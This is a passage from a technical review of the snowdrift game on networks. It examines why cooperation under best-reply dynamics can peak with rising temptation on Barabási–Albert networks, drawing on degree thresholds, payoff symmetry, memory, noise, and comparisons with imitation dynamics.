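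They also listed every equilibrium of two twenty-player networks with an average degree of four. On the network where every player had four neighbours, between four and eight players contributed. On the scale-free network, between four and twelve did, so cooperation could range from 20% to 60% under the same incentives, depending on which players contributed. They warn that other small networks built in the same way have very different sets of equilibria, so the exact numbers matter less than the wide range.

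Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2014), in *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games*, simulated the best-shot game with 10,000 memoryless players, a tenth of whom updated in each round. Under best reply, players with few neighbours tended to contribute and players with many tended not to, because a player with many neighbours is more likely to have one who contributes. Scale-free networks had more contributors than random networks with the same number of links, where degrees vary much less.

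The symmetry between r and 1 − r implies the opposite pattern for the snowdrift game near r = 0. Hubs should cooperate, small-degree nodes should defect, and scale-free networks should have fewer cooperators than random networks. The first two predictions fit what Wang and colleagues saw at r = 0.1. The third suggests that cooperation can rise on scale-free networks partly because the hubs keep it low when r is low. The best-shot simulations can't show this rise, since changing the cost of contributing does not change anyone's best reply in that game.

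More recent work also suggests that hubs matter. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (2025) examined how often best-reply players reach each equilibrium. In games where players want to differ from their neighbours, only networks with unequal degrees had equilibria that strongly attracted the players. In the equilibria they reached most often, the players formed layers, with adjacent layers taking opposite actions.

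Simulations by Roca and colleagues seem to contradict this. They ran best reply without memory on many networks, including BA networks with average degrees of four and eight, and reported that the network made almost no difference. In the snowdrift game they saw only slight differences in the steps. If cooperation on BA networks stayed close to the well-mixed level, it would fall as r rises.

However, their comparison was too coarse to rule out a rise. They averaged cooperation over all snowdrift games with S between 0 and 1 and T between 1 and 2. Exchanging S with T − 1 turns the threshold into one minus itself, so from an even start every game in this range has a mirror image, and the average must be one half on any network. They also compared colour maps of cooperation for different values of S and T, but they counted square lattices as almost unaffected too, although cooperation on the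 lattice with eight neighbours was below the well-mixed level at low r and above it at high r. They could therefore have missed a modest rise over part of the range, though the maps do not provide evidence for one.

### Where the star misleads

On a star, a hub that switches to defection makes every leaf cooperate. Hubs on a BA network have less influence, because even the least connected players have a second neighbour. When r is below 0.5, a two-neighbour player responds to a hub's switch only if its other neighbour cooperates, because it is already cooperating if that neighbour defects. The gain in cooperation from each additional defecting hub therefore shrinks.

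Players who respond can in turn affect their own neighbours. In the best-shot game, Dall'Asta and colleagues proved that when a player in an equilibrium starts contributing, the resulting adjustments never spread more than two links away. Their proof does not cover lower values of r, where a player can have some cooperating neighbours and still cooperate.

A star also has no links between hubs. In a BA network hubs are linked, so a hub that defects gives neighbouring hubs a reason to cooperate, which works against a full takeover by defectors. In Bramoullé's network, this effect limits defectors to about a fraction r of the hubs. The limit should be weaker in BA networks, because other hubs make up only a small part of each hub's neighbourhood. In the simulations at r = 0.49, nearly all hubs did defect.

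The star is most misleading at high r. Cooperation on it rises all the way to r = 1, because a leaf with one neighbour never changes its rule. On a BA network with an average degree of four, half of the players have two neighbours, and at r = 0.5 they all switch from needing one defecting neighbour to needing two in order to cooperate.

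## Why does cooperation peak, and at which payoff?

Cooperation on a BA network with an average degree of four collapses just after its peak because players with two neighbours change their rule at r = 0.5. Cooperation also drops at r = 1/3 and r = 2/3, where players with three neighbours change theirs. It can rise only between these values, so it peaks just before one of them.

### Whole-number thresholds

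A player does better by cooperating when more than a share r of its neighbours defect. For a player with k neighbours, the minimum number of defectors that makes cooperation the better choice is a whole number, so it rises only when r passes 1/k, 2/k and so on, up to (k − 1)/k. With three neighbours, at least one must defect when r is below 1/3, two when r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and all three when r is higher. The player's best reply to any given neighbourhood is therefore the same at r = 0.34 as at r = 0.66.

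The same holds if the lone cooperator's payoff S and the temptation T vary separately. The share of defecting neighbours that a player needs in order to cooperate is then (T − 1)/(S + T − 1), and the rule for a player with k neighbours changes when this share passes 1/k, 2/k and so on. With two neighbours, the rule changes when T − 1, the advantage of defecting against a cooperator, rises above S, the advantage of cooperating with a defector.

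### Why the lattice has steps but no peak

On a lattice, every player has the same number of neighbours, so all change their rule at the same values of r. This produces the steps in the cooperation level.

Sysi-Aho and colleagues also derived limits on the cooperation level, which help explain why the steps lead downwards. Once players have settled, cooperators make up at most 1 − r of a cooperator's neighbours and at least 1 − r of a defector's. Let a and b be the averages of these two shares. Every player on a lattice belongs to equally many neighbourhoods, so the average over all neighbourhoods must equal the cooperation level itself:

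f_C = a·f_C + b·(1 − f_C)

The cooperation level is highest when a = 1 − r and b = 1, and lowest when a = 0 and b = 1 − r. It therefore lies between (1 − r)/(2 − r) and 1/(1 + r). This range is 47% to 91% at r = 0.1 and 9% to 53% at r = 0.9. Both limits fall as r increases, although they are too far apart to rule out a small rise in cooperation over some range of r.

The step about neighbourhoods fails on a scale-free network because a hub with fifty neighbours belongs to fifty neighbourhoods. The same algebra still works if we count link ends, one for each player a link joins, but it then limits the share of link ends that cooperators hold, not the share of players who cooperate. A higher r lowers the limits on cooperators' share of link ends, but the number of cooperators can still grow if cooperation moves from a few hubs to many nodes with few links.

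The star is the extreme case. Its hub has half of the link ends and its leaves have the other half. Cooperators therefore have exactly half of the link ends in both equilibria, even though only the hub cooperates in one and all the leaves cooperate in the other.

### Breaks on a scale-free network

On a BA network, players with different degrees change their rules at different values of r. A break is visible in the overall cooperation level only if many players change at once, so its size depends on how common each degree is. The usual approximation for the share of players with degree k, 2m²/k³, is useless for the smallest degrees. With m = 2 it would give every player two neighbours. Hou, Kong and colleagues (2008), in *Degree-distribution stability of scale-free networks*, proved that on a large network the share is

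P(k) = 2m(m + 1) / [k(k + 1)(k + 2)]

The table applies this formula to the two networks in the memory game.

| neighbours | values of r up to 0.5 at which the rule changes | share of players, average degree 4 | share of players, average degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 50% | none |
| 3 | 1/3 | 20% | none |
| 4 | 1/4, 1/2 | 10% | 33% |
| 5 | 1/5, 2/5 | 6% | 19% |
| 6 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 4% | 12% |
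| 7 | 1/7, 2/7, 3/7 | 2% | 8% |
| 8 or more | many | 8% | 28% |

For an average degree of four, the main breaks should be at r = 1/2, because of the players with two neighbours, and at 1/3 and 2/3, because of those with three. The simulations match this. Wang and colleagues describe one continuous section of the curve from r = 0.34 to r = 0.49. If they sampled r in steps of 0.01, as these figures suggest, those are the first and last values they tried between 1/3 and 1/2, and the reported peak at 0.49 is the last sampled point before the two-neighbour players change their rule.

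They also noticed that the number of continuous sections equals the average degree, but they did not derive this. The two most common degrees, which are m and m + 1 when each newcomer makes m links, are enough to explain it. Players with m neighbours change their rule at m − 1 values of r, and players with m + 1 neighbours change theirs at m values. These values are all different, so there are 2m − 1 breaks and 2m sections, and the average degree is also 2m.

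The length of the players' memory affected how many players cooperated in each section, but not where the sudden falls occurred. We would expect this if the positions of the falls depend only on when players of each degree change their rule.

### The rise between the breaks

Between r = 1/3 and r = 1/2, players with two, three, four or six neighbours don't change their rules. They make up 84% of the population when the average degree is four. The remaining 16%, who have five neighbours or at least seven, hold about 45% of the link ends. A hub with fifty neighbours changes its rule eight times within this range. As r rises, the 16% become more inclined to defect, while the other players keep responding to them by the same rules.

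To estimate roughly how much cooperation this can add, suppose that every neighbour cooperates with the same probability, whoever the player is. If that probability is above 1 − r, most hubs do better by defecting, which lowers it, and if it is below 1 − r, most hubs cooperate, which raises it. The hubs therefore keep the probability near 1 − r, where they are almost indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

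When r is below 0.5, a player with two neighbours defects only if both of them cooperate. If each neighbour independently cooperates with probability 1 − r, the player cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − r)². When r is above 0.5, the player cooperates only if both neighbours defect, which under the same assumption has probability r².

| r | probability that a two-neighbour player cooperates |
|---|---|
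| 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.51 | 0.26 |

The probability rises steadily up to r = 0.5, where it drops from 0.75 to 0.25. It then rises again.

The same assumption gives a rough size for each break. At r = 0.5, the players who switch to defection are those with two neighbours, one cooperating and one defecting. They are half of the two-neighbour players and a quarter of the population. At r = 1/3, the players who switch are mainly those with three neighbours, exactly one of whom defects, and they make up about 9% of the population. The break that four-neighbour players should cause at r = 1/4 involves only about 4%, which may be why it does not count among the four sections. These are only the immediate losses, because other players respond to the new defectors by cooperating.

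Independence is a strong assumption. *Evolutionary network games* (Cimini 2017) describes it as the basis of the mean-field method, in which a player faces average neighbours instead of particular ones. A refined version lets a neighbour's probability of cooperating depend on that neighbour's degree. In a real BA network, none of a two-neighbour player's neighbours have only two neighbours themselves. If the degrees of linked players were uncorrelated, a quarter would, by a formula that Fotouhi and Rabbat give for comparison. Two-neighbour players therefore meet more hubs than the calculation assumes. Nearly all hubs defected in the simulations at r = 0.49, so 0.74 is probably too low there.

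The refined method can also check whether neighbours cooperate with probability near 1 − r. Cimini and colleagues used it in the best-shot game to look for the one probability consistent with the best replies of players of every degree. The next table does the same for the snowdrift game on a large BA network with average degree four. It is an unpublished illustration with approximate figures.

| r | a neighbour cooperates | two-neighbour players cooperate | all players cooperate |
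|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

A neighbour's probability of cooperating is close to 1 − r at r = 0.49 but clearly below 1 − r when r is lower, so cooperation among two-neighbour players rises less than in the simpler calculation. Overall cooperation still drops at r = 1/3, recovers by r = 0.49 and collapses at r = 1/2.

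However, the table doesn't reproduce the rise in cooperation over the whole lower half of the range. It gives almost the same level of cooperation at r = 0.1 as at r = 0.49, and slightly more at r = 0.33. In the simulations, cooperation was low at r = 0.1 because small-degree players defected while the hubs cooperated, as on a star. A calculation that treats neighbours as independent can't capture that pattern.

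*Behavioral alignment in social networks* gives some idea of how strongly hubs can constrain the other players' actions. On networks of thirty players with an average degree of four, the anti-coordination game had fewer equilibria when degrees were more unequal. The paper's explanation is that most players take the opposite action to most of the hubs, so few combinations remain once the hubs' actions are fixed. So while whole-number thresholds explain the positions of the breaks fairly well, the height of the peak compared with low r depends on which players occupy the hubs.

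Cooperation also rose more steeply between r = 0.34 and r = 0.49 when players had longer memories. In this range, Wang and colleagues found that a longer memory lowered cooperation when r was below 0.42, raised it when r was above 0.42, and made no difference at 0.42. The calculation above does not include memory, so it does not explain this effect.

### An average degree of eight

The match is looser for an average degree of eight, where cooperation peaked at r = 0.16. This is the largest two-decimal value below 1/6, where players with six neighbours first change their rule. But only 12% of players have six neighbours. Players with five, who first change at 1/5, are more common, and players with four, who first change at 1/4, are the most common.

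For the most common players, those with four neighbours, the simple calculation would put the peaks elsewhere, just below r = 1/4 and r = 1/2. If each neighbour cooperates with probability 1 − r, such a player cooperates with probability 0.50 at r = 0.16 and 0.67 at r = 0.24. This probability falls to 0.28 at r = 0.26 and reaches 0.67 again at r = 0.49.

The peak may come earlier because the breaks are close together. Below r = 1/6, every player with six or fewer neighbours cooperates as long as at least one neighbour defects. These players are 64% of the population, and between 1/6 and 1/4 they all start to need at least two defecting neighbours to cooperate. That leaves only a narrow range of r in which the hubs can make up the losses. On the network with an average degree of four, the gap between 1/3 and 1/2 is twice as wide as the range from 1/6 to 1/4.

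This explains why cooperation might fail to recover after 1/6, but it is hard to reconcile with the number of sections. The eight reported sections fit breaks at the quarters and fifths, with none at 1/6. The first section would then run to r = 0.2, with the peak at 0.16 inside it rather than at its end. Perhaps the smaller breaks at 1/7 and 1/6 turn the curve down but are too small to mark separate sections. The published account does not list the break positions for this network, so settling this would require a finer simulation.

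Agreement is better near the middle of the range. Wang and colleagues again found a single section where the effect of memory reversed, this time at r = 0.45, which would fall within a section between 2/5 and 1/2.

### The mirror image above r = 0.5

Cooperation levels at r and 1 − r add up to 1 because the best-reply rule stays the same when the two actions swap names and r becomes 1 − r. Swapping the names throughout a complete record of a run at r, including in the players' memories, therefore gives a possible run at 1 − r on the same network.

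If the starting memories favour neither action, the renamed run is also as likely as the original. So for every run at r that ends with a given number of cooperators, there is an equally likely run at 1 − r that ends with the same number of defectors. The proof requires a tie-breaking rule that favours neither action, but ties occur only when r exactly equals one of the fractions at which some player changes its rule.

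The height of the peak determines how far cooperation falls at r = 0.5. If cooperation is f_C at r = 0.49, it is 1 − f_C at r = 0.51, a drop of 2f_C − 1. With a peak of 61%, as in the rough calculation, cooperation would drop by 22 percentage points.

The rising sections have mirror images too. Cooperation rises by the same amount from r = 0.51 to r = 0.66 as from r = 0.34 to r = 0.49, but starts from the trough. So on a BA network with an average degree of four, a greater temptation to defect increases cooperation on both sides of the collapse.

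The proof extends to rules in which the size of the payoff difference matters. The advantage of cooperating over defecting is k(1 − r) − m, where m is the number of cooperating neighbours. Swapping the names "cooperate" and "defect" and replacing r by 1 − r turns this into k·r − (k − m), which reverses its sign. The symmetry therefore holds for a noisy rule in which the chance of a mistake depends only on how much the player would lose by it.

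Qiu and colleagues found the symmetry in simulations on directed and undirected small-world networks. It broke down when they also let players occasionally copy a randomly chosen neighbour. Even a copying probability of 0.05 made a visible difference, and cooperation fell most at high r. They attributed the symmetry to self-questioning and its loss to copying.

But copying a random neighbour treats the two actions alike, so by the argument above it should not break the symmetry by itself. The cause may be that their model divides each player's probability of switching to the better action by 1 + r, which makes these switches less likely at high r but leaves the rate of copying unchanged. At r = 0.2, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours switches to defection with probability 0.17. In the mirror-image situation, at r = 0.8, a defector with four defecting neighbours switches to cooperation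 with probability 0.11. Without copying, this difference mainly affects how quickly players settle, but with copying it also changes how often players switch to the better action relative to how often they copy.

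## What does the effect require: memory, exact choice or unequal numbers of neighbours?

Under exact best reply, cooperation can rise gradually with r only if players have unequal numbers of neighbours. The rise probably does not require memory, although the published simulations with and without memory seem to conflict. Choice need not be exact either, but a rough calculation suggests that mistakes lower the peak in cooperation and, if common enough, remove it.

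### Memory

Wang and colleagues found that, on BA networks, cooperation followed the same trend and dropped at the same values of r for every memory longer than one round. This is evidence against memory as the cause of the rise, because its length should then affect the shape of the curve.

Memory length, M, did affect the level of cooperation, but the effect depended on the lattice and on r. On the four-neighbour lattice, longer memories lowered cooperation when r was below 0.5. On the eight-neighbour lattice, cooperation was lowest at M = 23 when r was below 1/8, grew with M when r was between 1/8 and 1/4, and was highest at M = 5 when r was between 1/4 and 1/2.

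At M = 1, the obvious control for memory, the whole population swings back and forth. Wang and colleagues concluded from these swings that their game does not reduce to the memoryless one that Sysi-Aho and colleagues ran on lattices. But the two games also differ in timing, because the lattice players moved one at a time and Wang and colleagues' players all moved at once. Cooperation in the lattice game settled at the same level whether a discontented player switched with a probability of 1 or 0.001. The swings therefore come from simultaneous moves, and a fair memoryless control would let only some of the players update in each round.

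### Best reply without memory

Roca and colleagues used such a rule. In each round, a player switched to its best reply with probability p = 0.1 and otherwise kept its current action. Half the players cooperated at the start. The networks included square lattices, random networks with equal or unequal degrees, small-world networks, BA networks, and a second kind of scale-free network in which a player's neighbours are often linked to each other.

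They varied the lone cooperator's payoff S and the temptation T separately, which covers the snowdrift game and three others. Runs up to ten times longer gave the same results, as did p = 0.01 and one-at-a-time updating on the eight-neighbour lattice.

They concluded that best reply is insensitive to the network, because average cooperation over all snowdrift games was practically the same on every network, and so was the way cooperation depended on S and T, apart from "slight differences in the stepping".

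We cannot tell from the equal averages whether cooperation peaks, because when half the players start as cooperators, symmetry makes the average one half whether cooperation falls or rises with r. Roca and colleagues also started some runs with a third or two thirds of the players cooperating, where symmetry does not determine the average. But the network effects they report from those runs are in the stag hunt, a game in which the best reply is to match the other player.

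The claim about S and T does conflict with the 2006 curves. A best replier responds only to the ratio of T − 1 to S, so a map of cooperation over all snowdrift games contains the whole curve of f_C against r. In a well-mixed population, cooperation falls from 0.90 at r = 0.1 to 0.51 at r = 0.49. On Wang and colleagues' BA network with an average degree of four, cooperation was higher at r = 0.49 than at r = 0.1. The two curves must therefore differ by more than 0.19 at one or both of these values.

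Roca and colleagues could have missed even a gap that large on a colour map. They also called the differences negligible on the four-neighbour lattice, where a gap of about the same size is unavoidable. When r is below 0.25 and the players have settled, every defector has four cooperating neighbours and every cooperator has at least one defecting neighbour. Since one defector can be a neighbour to only four cooperators, at least one player in five must defect. Cooperation is therefore at most 80%, while in a well-mixed population it approaches 100% as r approaches 0. The gap is at least ten percentage points at r = 0.1 and nearly twenty close to r = 0.

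So the differences described as "negligible" may have been as large as the one in dispute, though perhaps over a smaller range of payoffs. The two teams also agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Roca and colleagues note in their review that the steps appear on every network and vary mostly with the average degree, and Wang and colleagues also considered the average degree significant for cooperation.

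Simulations on BA networks by Gao and colleagues provide some evidence that cooperation can rise with the incentive to defect even without memory. They reported "interesting non-monotonic phenomena", but because of the ping-pong effect, their average curve could bend without a settled population cooperating more.

Settling the question would require running both rules on the same BA networks and plotting cooperation directly against r. The steps in r should be no larger than 0.01, because the reported peak and trough are only 0.02 apart. Avoiding exact fractions such as 1/2 and 1/3 would help, because ties between the two actions could affect the result there. The same share of players should update in each round under both rules, so that memory is the only difference. The results should also show which players cooperate, because the explanation for the rise depends on defectors taking the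 hubs. Roca and colleagues looked only at cooperation over the whole network.

The thresholds that explain the breaks and the rise in cooperation between them apply even to players without memory. If cooperation rose without memory, memory would be unnecessary. Cooperation could still fall, though, since even on a star with no memory, the order in which players move affects how often the hub ends up defecting. In that case, memory would presumably matter because it affects which of the many possible equilibria the players reach.

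### Exact choice

A player that delays a switch still makes its best reply eventually. A player that makes mistakes may cooperate when defecting pays more, or the reverse. The standard way to model this is to make the probability of cooperating depend on how much the player would gain by it:

P(cooperate) = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ))

Here Δ is the payoff from cooperating minus the payoff from defecting, which is k(1 − r) − m for a player with k neighbours, m of whom cooperate. When β is very large, the choice is almost exact, and when β is 0, the player cooperates with probability 1/2.

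Mistakes matter most near the breaks. For a player with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour, Δ is 1 − 2r, so the player gains 0.02 by cooperating at r = 0.49 and loses 0.02 at r = 0.51. Between these two values, an exact best replier switches from always cooperating to never cooperating, whereas with β = 10 the probability of cooperating falls only from 0.55 to 0.45.

A hub with fifty neighbours chooses far more reliably. If the share of cooperators among its neighbours is two percentage points above 1 − r, defecting yields a payoff 1 higher than cooperating. At β = 10, the hub makes the wrong choice less than once in 10,000 times. Moderate noise therefore makes players with few neighbours follow their rules less exactly, while hubs' choices stay nearly exact.

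The table shows estimates of how this changes the peak. As in the rough calculation for exact best reply, they assume that each neighbour cooperates independently with probability 1 − r. The estimates are illustrative, not published results.

| r | two-neighbour player cooperates, exact choice | β = 10 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
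| 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

At β = 10 the probability still peaks, but at r = 0.41 instead of just below 0.5, and the collapse becomes a gradual decline. At β = 2 both the peak and the decline disappear. This much noise is not unusual. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023), in *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma*, used the equivalent of β = 2 for players who could also choose a milder form of cooperation. Under that rule, both kinds of cooperator survived at every temptation they tried. But they used only square lattices, so their results do not show how such noise affects a peak on a scale-free network.

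Takesue compared exact and noisy choice in a snowdrift game with a third option, in which a player (a "loner") solves the problem alone for a fixed payoff. With exact choice, the mix of actions changed abruptly at certain values of the benefit b. Converted to r, these values were 3/4 and 1/4 for players with four neighbours, and 7/8 and 5/8 for players with eight. An ordinary snowdrift player with the same number of neighbours also changes its rule at these values. When Takesue added noise, the change from a population of loners to a mixture of all three actions became more gradual. With two neighbours per player, cooperation appeared gradually where it had jumped under exact choice.

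Qiu and colleagues added random copying to their model, which is a different kind of noise from mistakes. A player surrounded by cooperators can only copy cooperation, whereas a player who makes a mistake may cooperate or defect. At a rate of 0.1, copying smoothed the steps in cooperation and broke the symmetry between r and 1 − r. But their directed networks showed no peak even without copying, so the test cannot show whether a peak would survive it.

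Differences between players could blur the breaks even if everyone chose exactly. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026) shows that when best repliers each have their own payoffs, each also has their own threshold. If the players' values of r were spread evenly up to 0.1 either side of the average, the two-neighbour players would change their rule one after another as the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6, and cooperation would not collapse at a single value of r. The sharp peak at 0.49 therefore depends on everyone facing the same payoffs as well as on exact choice.

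### Unequal numbers of neighbours

If every player has the same number of neighbours, a gradual rise is impossible under exact best reply. On a four-neighbour lattice, for example, no player's rule changes between r = 0.25 and r = 0.5. If the players start with the same actions and move in the same order, they will make the same choices at r = 0.26 as at r = 0.49. The cooperation level therefore stays flat between the breaks. This is also true with memory, because the action a player stores depends only on which action would have given the higher payoff.

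In the simulations on lattices, cooperation dropped at the breaks. An upward jump would be odd, because at a break every player becomes less willing to cooperate for a given set of neighbours, but the limits on cooperation do not always rule it out. On the eight-neighbour lattice, for example, Sysi-Aho and colleagues' repeating blocks allowed the same range of cooperation, from 1/2 to 2/3, just below and just above r = 3/8.

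Qiu and colleagues' directed networks come closest to testing unequal numbers of neighbours separately from shortcuts. In an ordinary network, a player with many neighbours both responds to and affects many others. In the directed networks, every player responded to exactly four others, but the number of players each one affected varied. Cooperation never rose with r, so unequal influence was not enough to produce a rise when everyone had the same thresholds.

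However, the differences in influence were modest. If every link pointed to a player chosen at random, the number of players responding to any one player would average four, with a standard deviation of two. No player would have nearly as much influence as a hub on a BA network. A stronger test would give a few players hundreds of followers while every player still responded to four others. Under exact best reply, the cooperation level would still have to be flat between the breaks, but it might jump upwards at one of them.

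One-way links can also keep play from ever settling. Suppose three players form a ring, and each watches only the next and wants to do the opposite. With only two actions available, at least one player always matches the player it watches and wants to switch, so the ring never settles. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (2025) warns that best reply can get trapped in such cycles in anti-coordination games. This cannot happen when players move one at a time, all links run both ways and everyone has the same snowdrift payoffs. The difference between Qiu and colleagues' result and the 2006 one may therefore be partly due to the direction of the links, as well as to the thresholds.

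Yang, Zhang and Liu (2018), in *Self-questioning dynamical evolutionary game in small-world networks*, tried to separate the effects of shortcuts and unequal degrees by comparing three kinds of network. They treated the game as a version of the Ising model, in which physicists represent a magnet as a collection of spins that point up or down. For the snowdrift game, count each cooperator as +1 and each defector as −1, and let s be the sum over a player's neighbours. The advantage of cooperating is then

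k(1/2 − r) − s/2

The first part acts like an external magnetic field. It pushes players towards cooperation when r is below 0.5 and towards defection when r is above 0.5, with a strength proportional to the number of neighbours. The second part pushes each player to differ from its neighbours.

Yang and colleagues found that when the field favours cooperation, shortcuts increase cooperation and unequal degrees reduce it. Their players also cared about their opponents' payoffs, so their field does not correspond exactly to r, but both findings fit the snowdrift results. In Qiu and colleagues' networks, where everyone responds to the same number of others, shortcuts raised cooperation when r was below 0.5 and lowered it when r was above 0.5. On BA networks, unequal degrees also seem to reduce cooperation at low r.

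The effect depends on which numbers of neighbours are common, as well as on how unequal they are. On a BA network where players have four neighbours on average, half of the players have two, and these players keep the same rule up to r = 0.5. On a random network with the same average, only about 15% have two neighbours, while about 16% have five, and players with five change their rule at r = 0.4.

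In the calculation that treats neighbours as independent, cooperation on this random network falls from about 0.56 at r = 0.35 to 0.54 at r = 0.49, while on the BA network it rises from 0.57 to 0.61. This rough estimate suggests that moderately unequal degrees may not be enough to produce the rise. It seems to need both many players whose rule stays fixed over a wide range of r and a well-connected minority whose rule keeps changing.

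### What has been tried on other networks

The table lists the main simulations of best reply and similar rules by type of network.

| network | simulations | did cooperation rise with r? |
|---|---|---|
| lattices | Sysi-Aho and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | no, it fell in steps |
| small-world, one-way links | Qiu and colleagues | no |
| small-world, two-way links | Wang and colleagues, early version | yes, to a modest peak near r = 0.2 |
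| small-world, two-way links, with opting out | Alfinito and colleagues | no rise reported |
| BA, with memory | Wang and colleagues | yes, to a peak at r = 0.49 or 0.16 |
| BA, without memory | Gao and colleagues | non-monotonic, but with oscillations |
| random, BA and clustered scale-free, without memory | Roca and colleagues | colour maps too coarse to tell |

The small-world results are the hardest to reconcile. Qiu and colleagues also tested rewired networks with two-way links, but at only five values of r, which is too few to find a modest peak. Alfinito and colleagues rewired either a tenth or half of the links. When r was low, no players opted out in the end, so they were effectively playing the original memory game, and cooperation still showed traces of the steps seen on the lattice. They concluded that the game was rather insensitive to shortcuts and that more rewiring reduced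 cooperation only slightly.

The gradual mechanism that works on BA networks can hardly explain the small-world peak in the early version of Wang and colleagues' paper. Below r = 0.2, the rule changes only for players with six or more neighbours, and with a tenth of the links rewired, only about one player in seventy has that many.

The peak might instead be a small upward jump. About 14% of the players on such a network have five neighbours, and they change their rule at r = 0.2, before the four-neighbour players change theirs at r = 0.25. Between these values, the five-neighbour players are more inclined to defect, while the majority follow the same rule as before. If enough of the majority responded by cooperating, total cooperation could rise. Cooperation should then be highest, and flat, between r = 0.2 and r = 0.25. A simulation with steps of 0.01 in r could check this.

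No published curve for random networks or clustered scale-free networks seems to have values of r spaced closely enough to show whether cooperation rises. Nobody seems to have tested best reply this way on a network recorded from real social contacts either. Real networks usually contain many triangles, in which two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other. The three players in a triangle cannot all choose differently, so triangles might weaken the pattern of defecting hubs and cooperating small-degree nodes.

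*Behavioral alignment in social networks* is the most detailed recent study of how triangles affect best reply. It started from rings in which every player had the same number of neighbours, then added or removed triangles without changing that number. With more triangles, anti-coordinating players had more equilibria and needed fewer switches to reach one. But because all players had equally many neighbours, cooperation could not have risen gradually on these networks.

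Players in the same study had no memory, so its simulations of networks with hubs could test whether cooperation can rise with temptation without it. The simulations cover three thresholds, 0.26, 0.37 and 0.49, with thirty million runs on each network. A player chooses the first of two actions when the share of its neighbours choosing it is below the threshold. If that action is cooperation, thresholds of 0.49 and 0.37 correspond to r = 0.51 and r = 0.63. Both values lie between 1/2 and 2/3, where players with two, three, four or six neighbours do not change their rule and where cooperation rose on the BA network with memory. The study mainly reports the number of equilibria and the time taken to reach them, but the same runs could also show how many players cooperate at each threshold. If more players cooperated at r = 0.63 than at r = 0.51, cooperation would have risen with temptation even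 though players had no memory.

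## Does the effect appear when players copy successful neighbours?

The main simulations of the snowdrift game with imitation show no such peak. When players copy neighbours who earn more, nodes with few neighbours adopt the same strategy as the hubs instead of the opposite one, so if a greater temptation made hubs defect, defection would spread. Under one form of copying, cooperation rises slightly with temptation over short ranges, but only in the prisoner's dilemma and for different reasons.

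### What copying does to a hub

In this example, players on the same star with 99 leaves imitate under the proportional rule. Each compares its total payoff with that of one randomly chosen neighbour.

If the hub defects and all the leaves cooperate, the result is an equilibrium with 99 cooperators under best reply, but it cannot last under imitation. The hub earns 99(1 + r) and each leaf earns 1 − r, so the leaves copy the hub. Each leaf that switches lowers the hub's payoff by 1 + r, and in the end everyone defects and earns nothing. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (Nath, Sinha and Roy, 2021) gives an example with a five-leaf star in a prisoner's dilemma where T is 1.01 and a cooperator who meets a defector gets nothing. The defecting hub earns 5.05, and every leaf copies it in the next round with probability 1.

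Now suppose the hub cooperates and all the leaves defect. The hub earns 99(1 − r) and each leaf earns 1 + r, so the hub earns more when r is below 0.98. Each leaf that copies the hub raises the hub's payoff by r, and once every leaf cooperates, no defector is left to copy.

If every player starts as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability, the hub almost certainly earns more than its leaves from the start, whatever the value of r. Everyone ends up adopting the hub's initial strategy, so average cooperation is one half at every r. Under best reply, average cooperation on the same star rose with r.

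In a larger network, a defecting hub also competes with other hubs. Suppose a defecting hub and a cooperating hub are linked, each has 50 leaves, all the leaves start as cooperators, and r is 0.5. The defecting hub initially earns 76.5 and the cooperating hub earns 50.5, so the cooperating hub might start defecting if it compared payoffs at this point. But each hub picks the other for comparison only once in 51 rounds on average, and the defecting hub's leaves copy it almost at once, so they usually defect before the hubs compare payoffs. The defecting hub's payoff then falls to the 1.5 it gets from the other hub. After that, each time it compares itself with the cooperating hub, it switches to cooperation with probability 0.64. If it switches, its leaves follow.

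*Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) gives an example from a BA network with a temptation of 1.5. The last defecting hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 rounds, and cooperation then rose rapidly as the hub's neighbours copied it.

Brask and Brask (2019), in *Connected cooperators and Trojan horses*, tested the influence of hubs by changing where cooperators started. In every run, half of the 1,000 players cooperated at first. On BA networks with an average degree of ten, placing these cooperators mainly on high-degree nodes raised the final cooperation level at every payoff tested, in both the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma. It made almost no difference on random networks, where degrees vary much less. According to the paper, well-connected cooperators do well because more players compare themselves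 with them and because they can earn a higher total payoff.

### Scale-free networks

Santos and Pacheco reported in 2005 that cooperators dominated BA networks over the whole range of payoffs in both games. In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (2006), Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts varied the temptation T and the lone cooperator's payoff S separately, with 10,000 players on several kinds of network. The table gives their results for the snowdrift game.

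| network | outcome under imitation |
|---|---|
| everyone linked to everyone | cooperators and defectors coexist |
| random, with slightly unequal degrees | more cooperation; defectors outnumber cooperators only at high temptation |
| scale-free, with links otherwise random | cooperators dominate at every temptation |
| BA | defectors die out |

Populations of 100 to 100,000 players gave the same results. On BA networks, cooperation cannot rise with temptation because everyone already cooperates when temptation is low.

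The mirror image above r = 0.5 also disappears, because everyone cooperates at both r and 1 − r. Imitators respond to what others earn. Two linked cooperators earn 1 each and two linked defectors earn nothing, so swapping the names of the two actions changes the game for them.

When defectors survive on scale-free networks, cooperation falls as the temptation to defect rises. Nath and colleagues found this in simulations of the prisoner's dilemma on many scale-free networks with 1,024 players and an average degree of four.

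### Total or average payoff

To see how much cooperation depends on the hubs' high totals, Szolnoki and colleagues mixed total and average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma on BA networks with an average degree of four. A player with k neighbours and a total payoff of P competed with

αP + (1 − α)P/k

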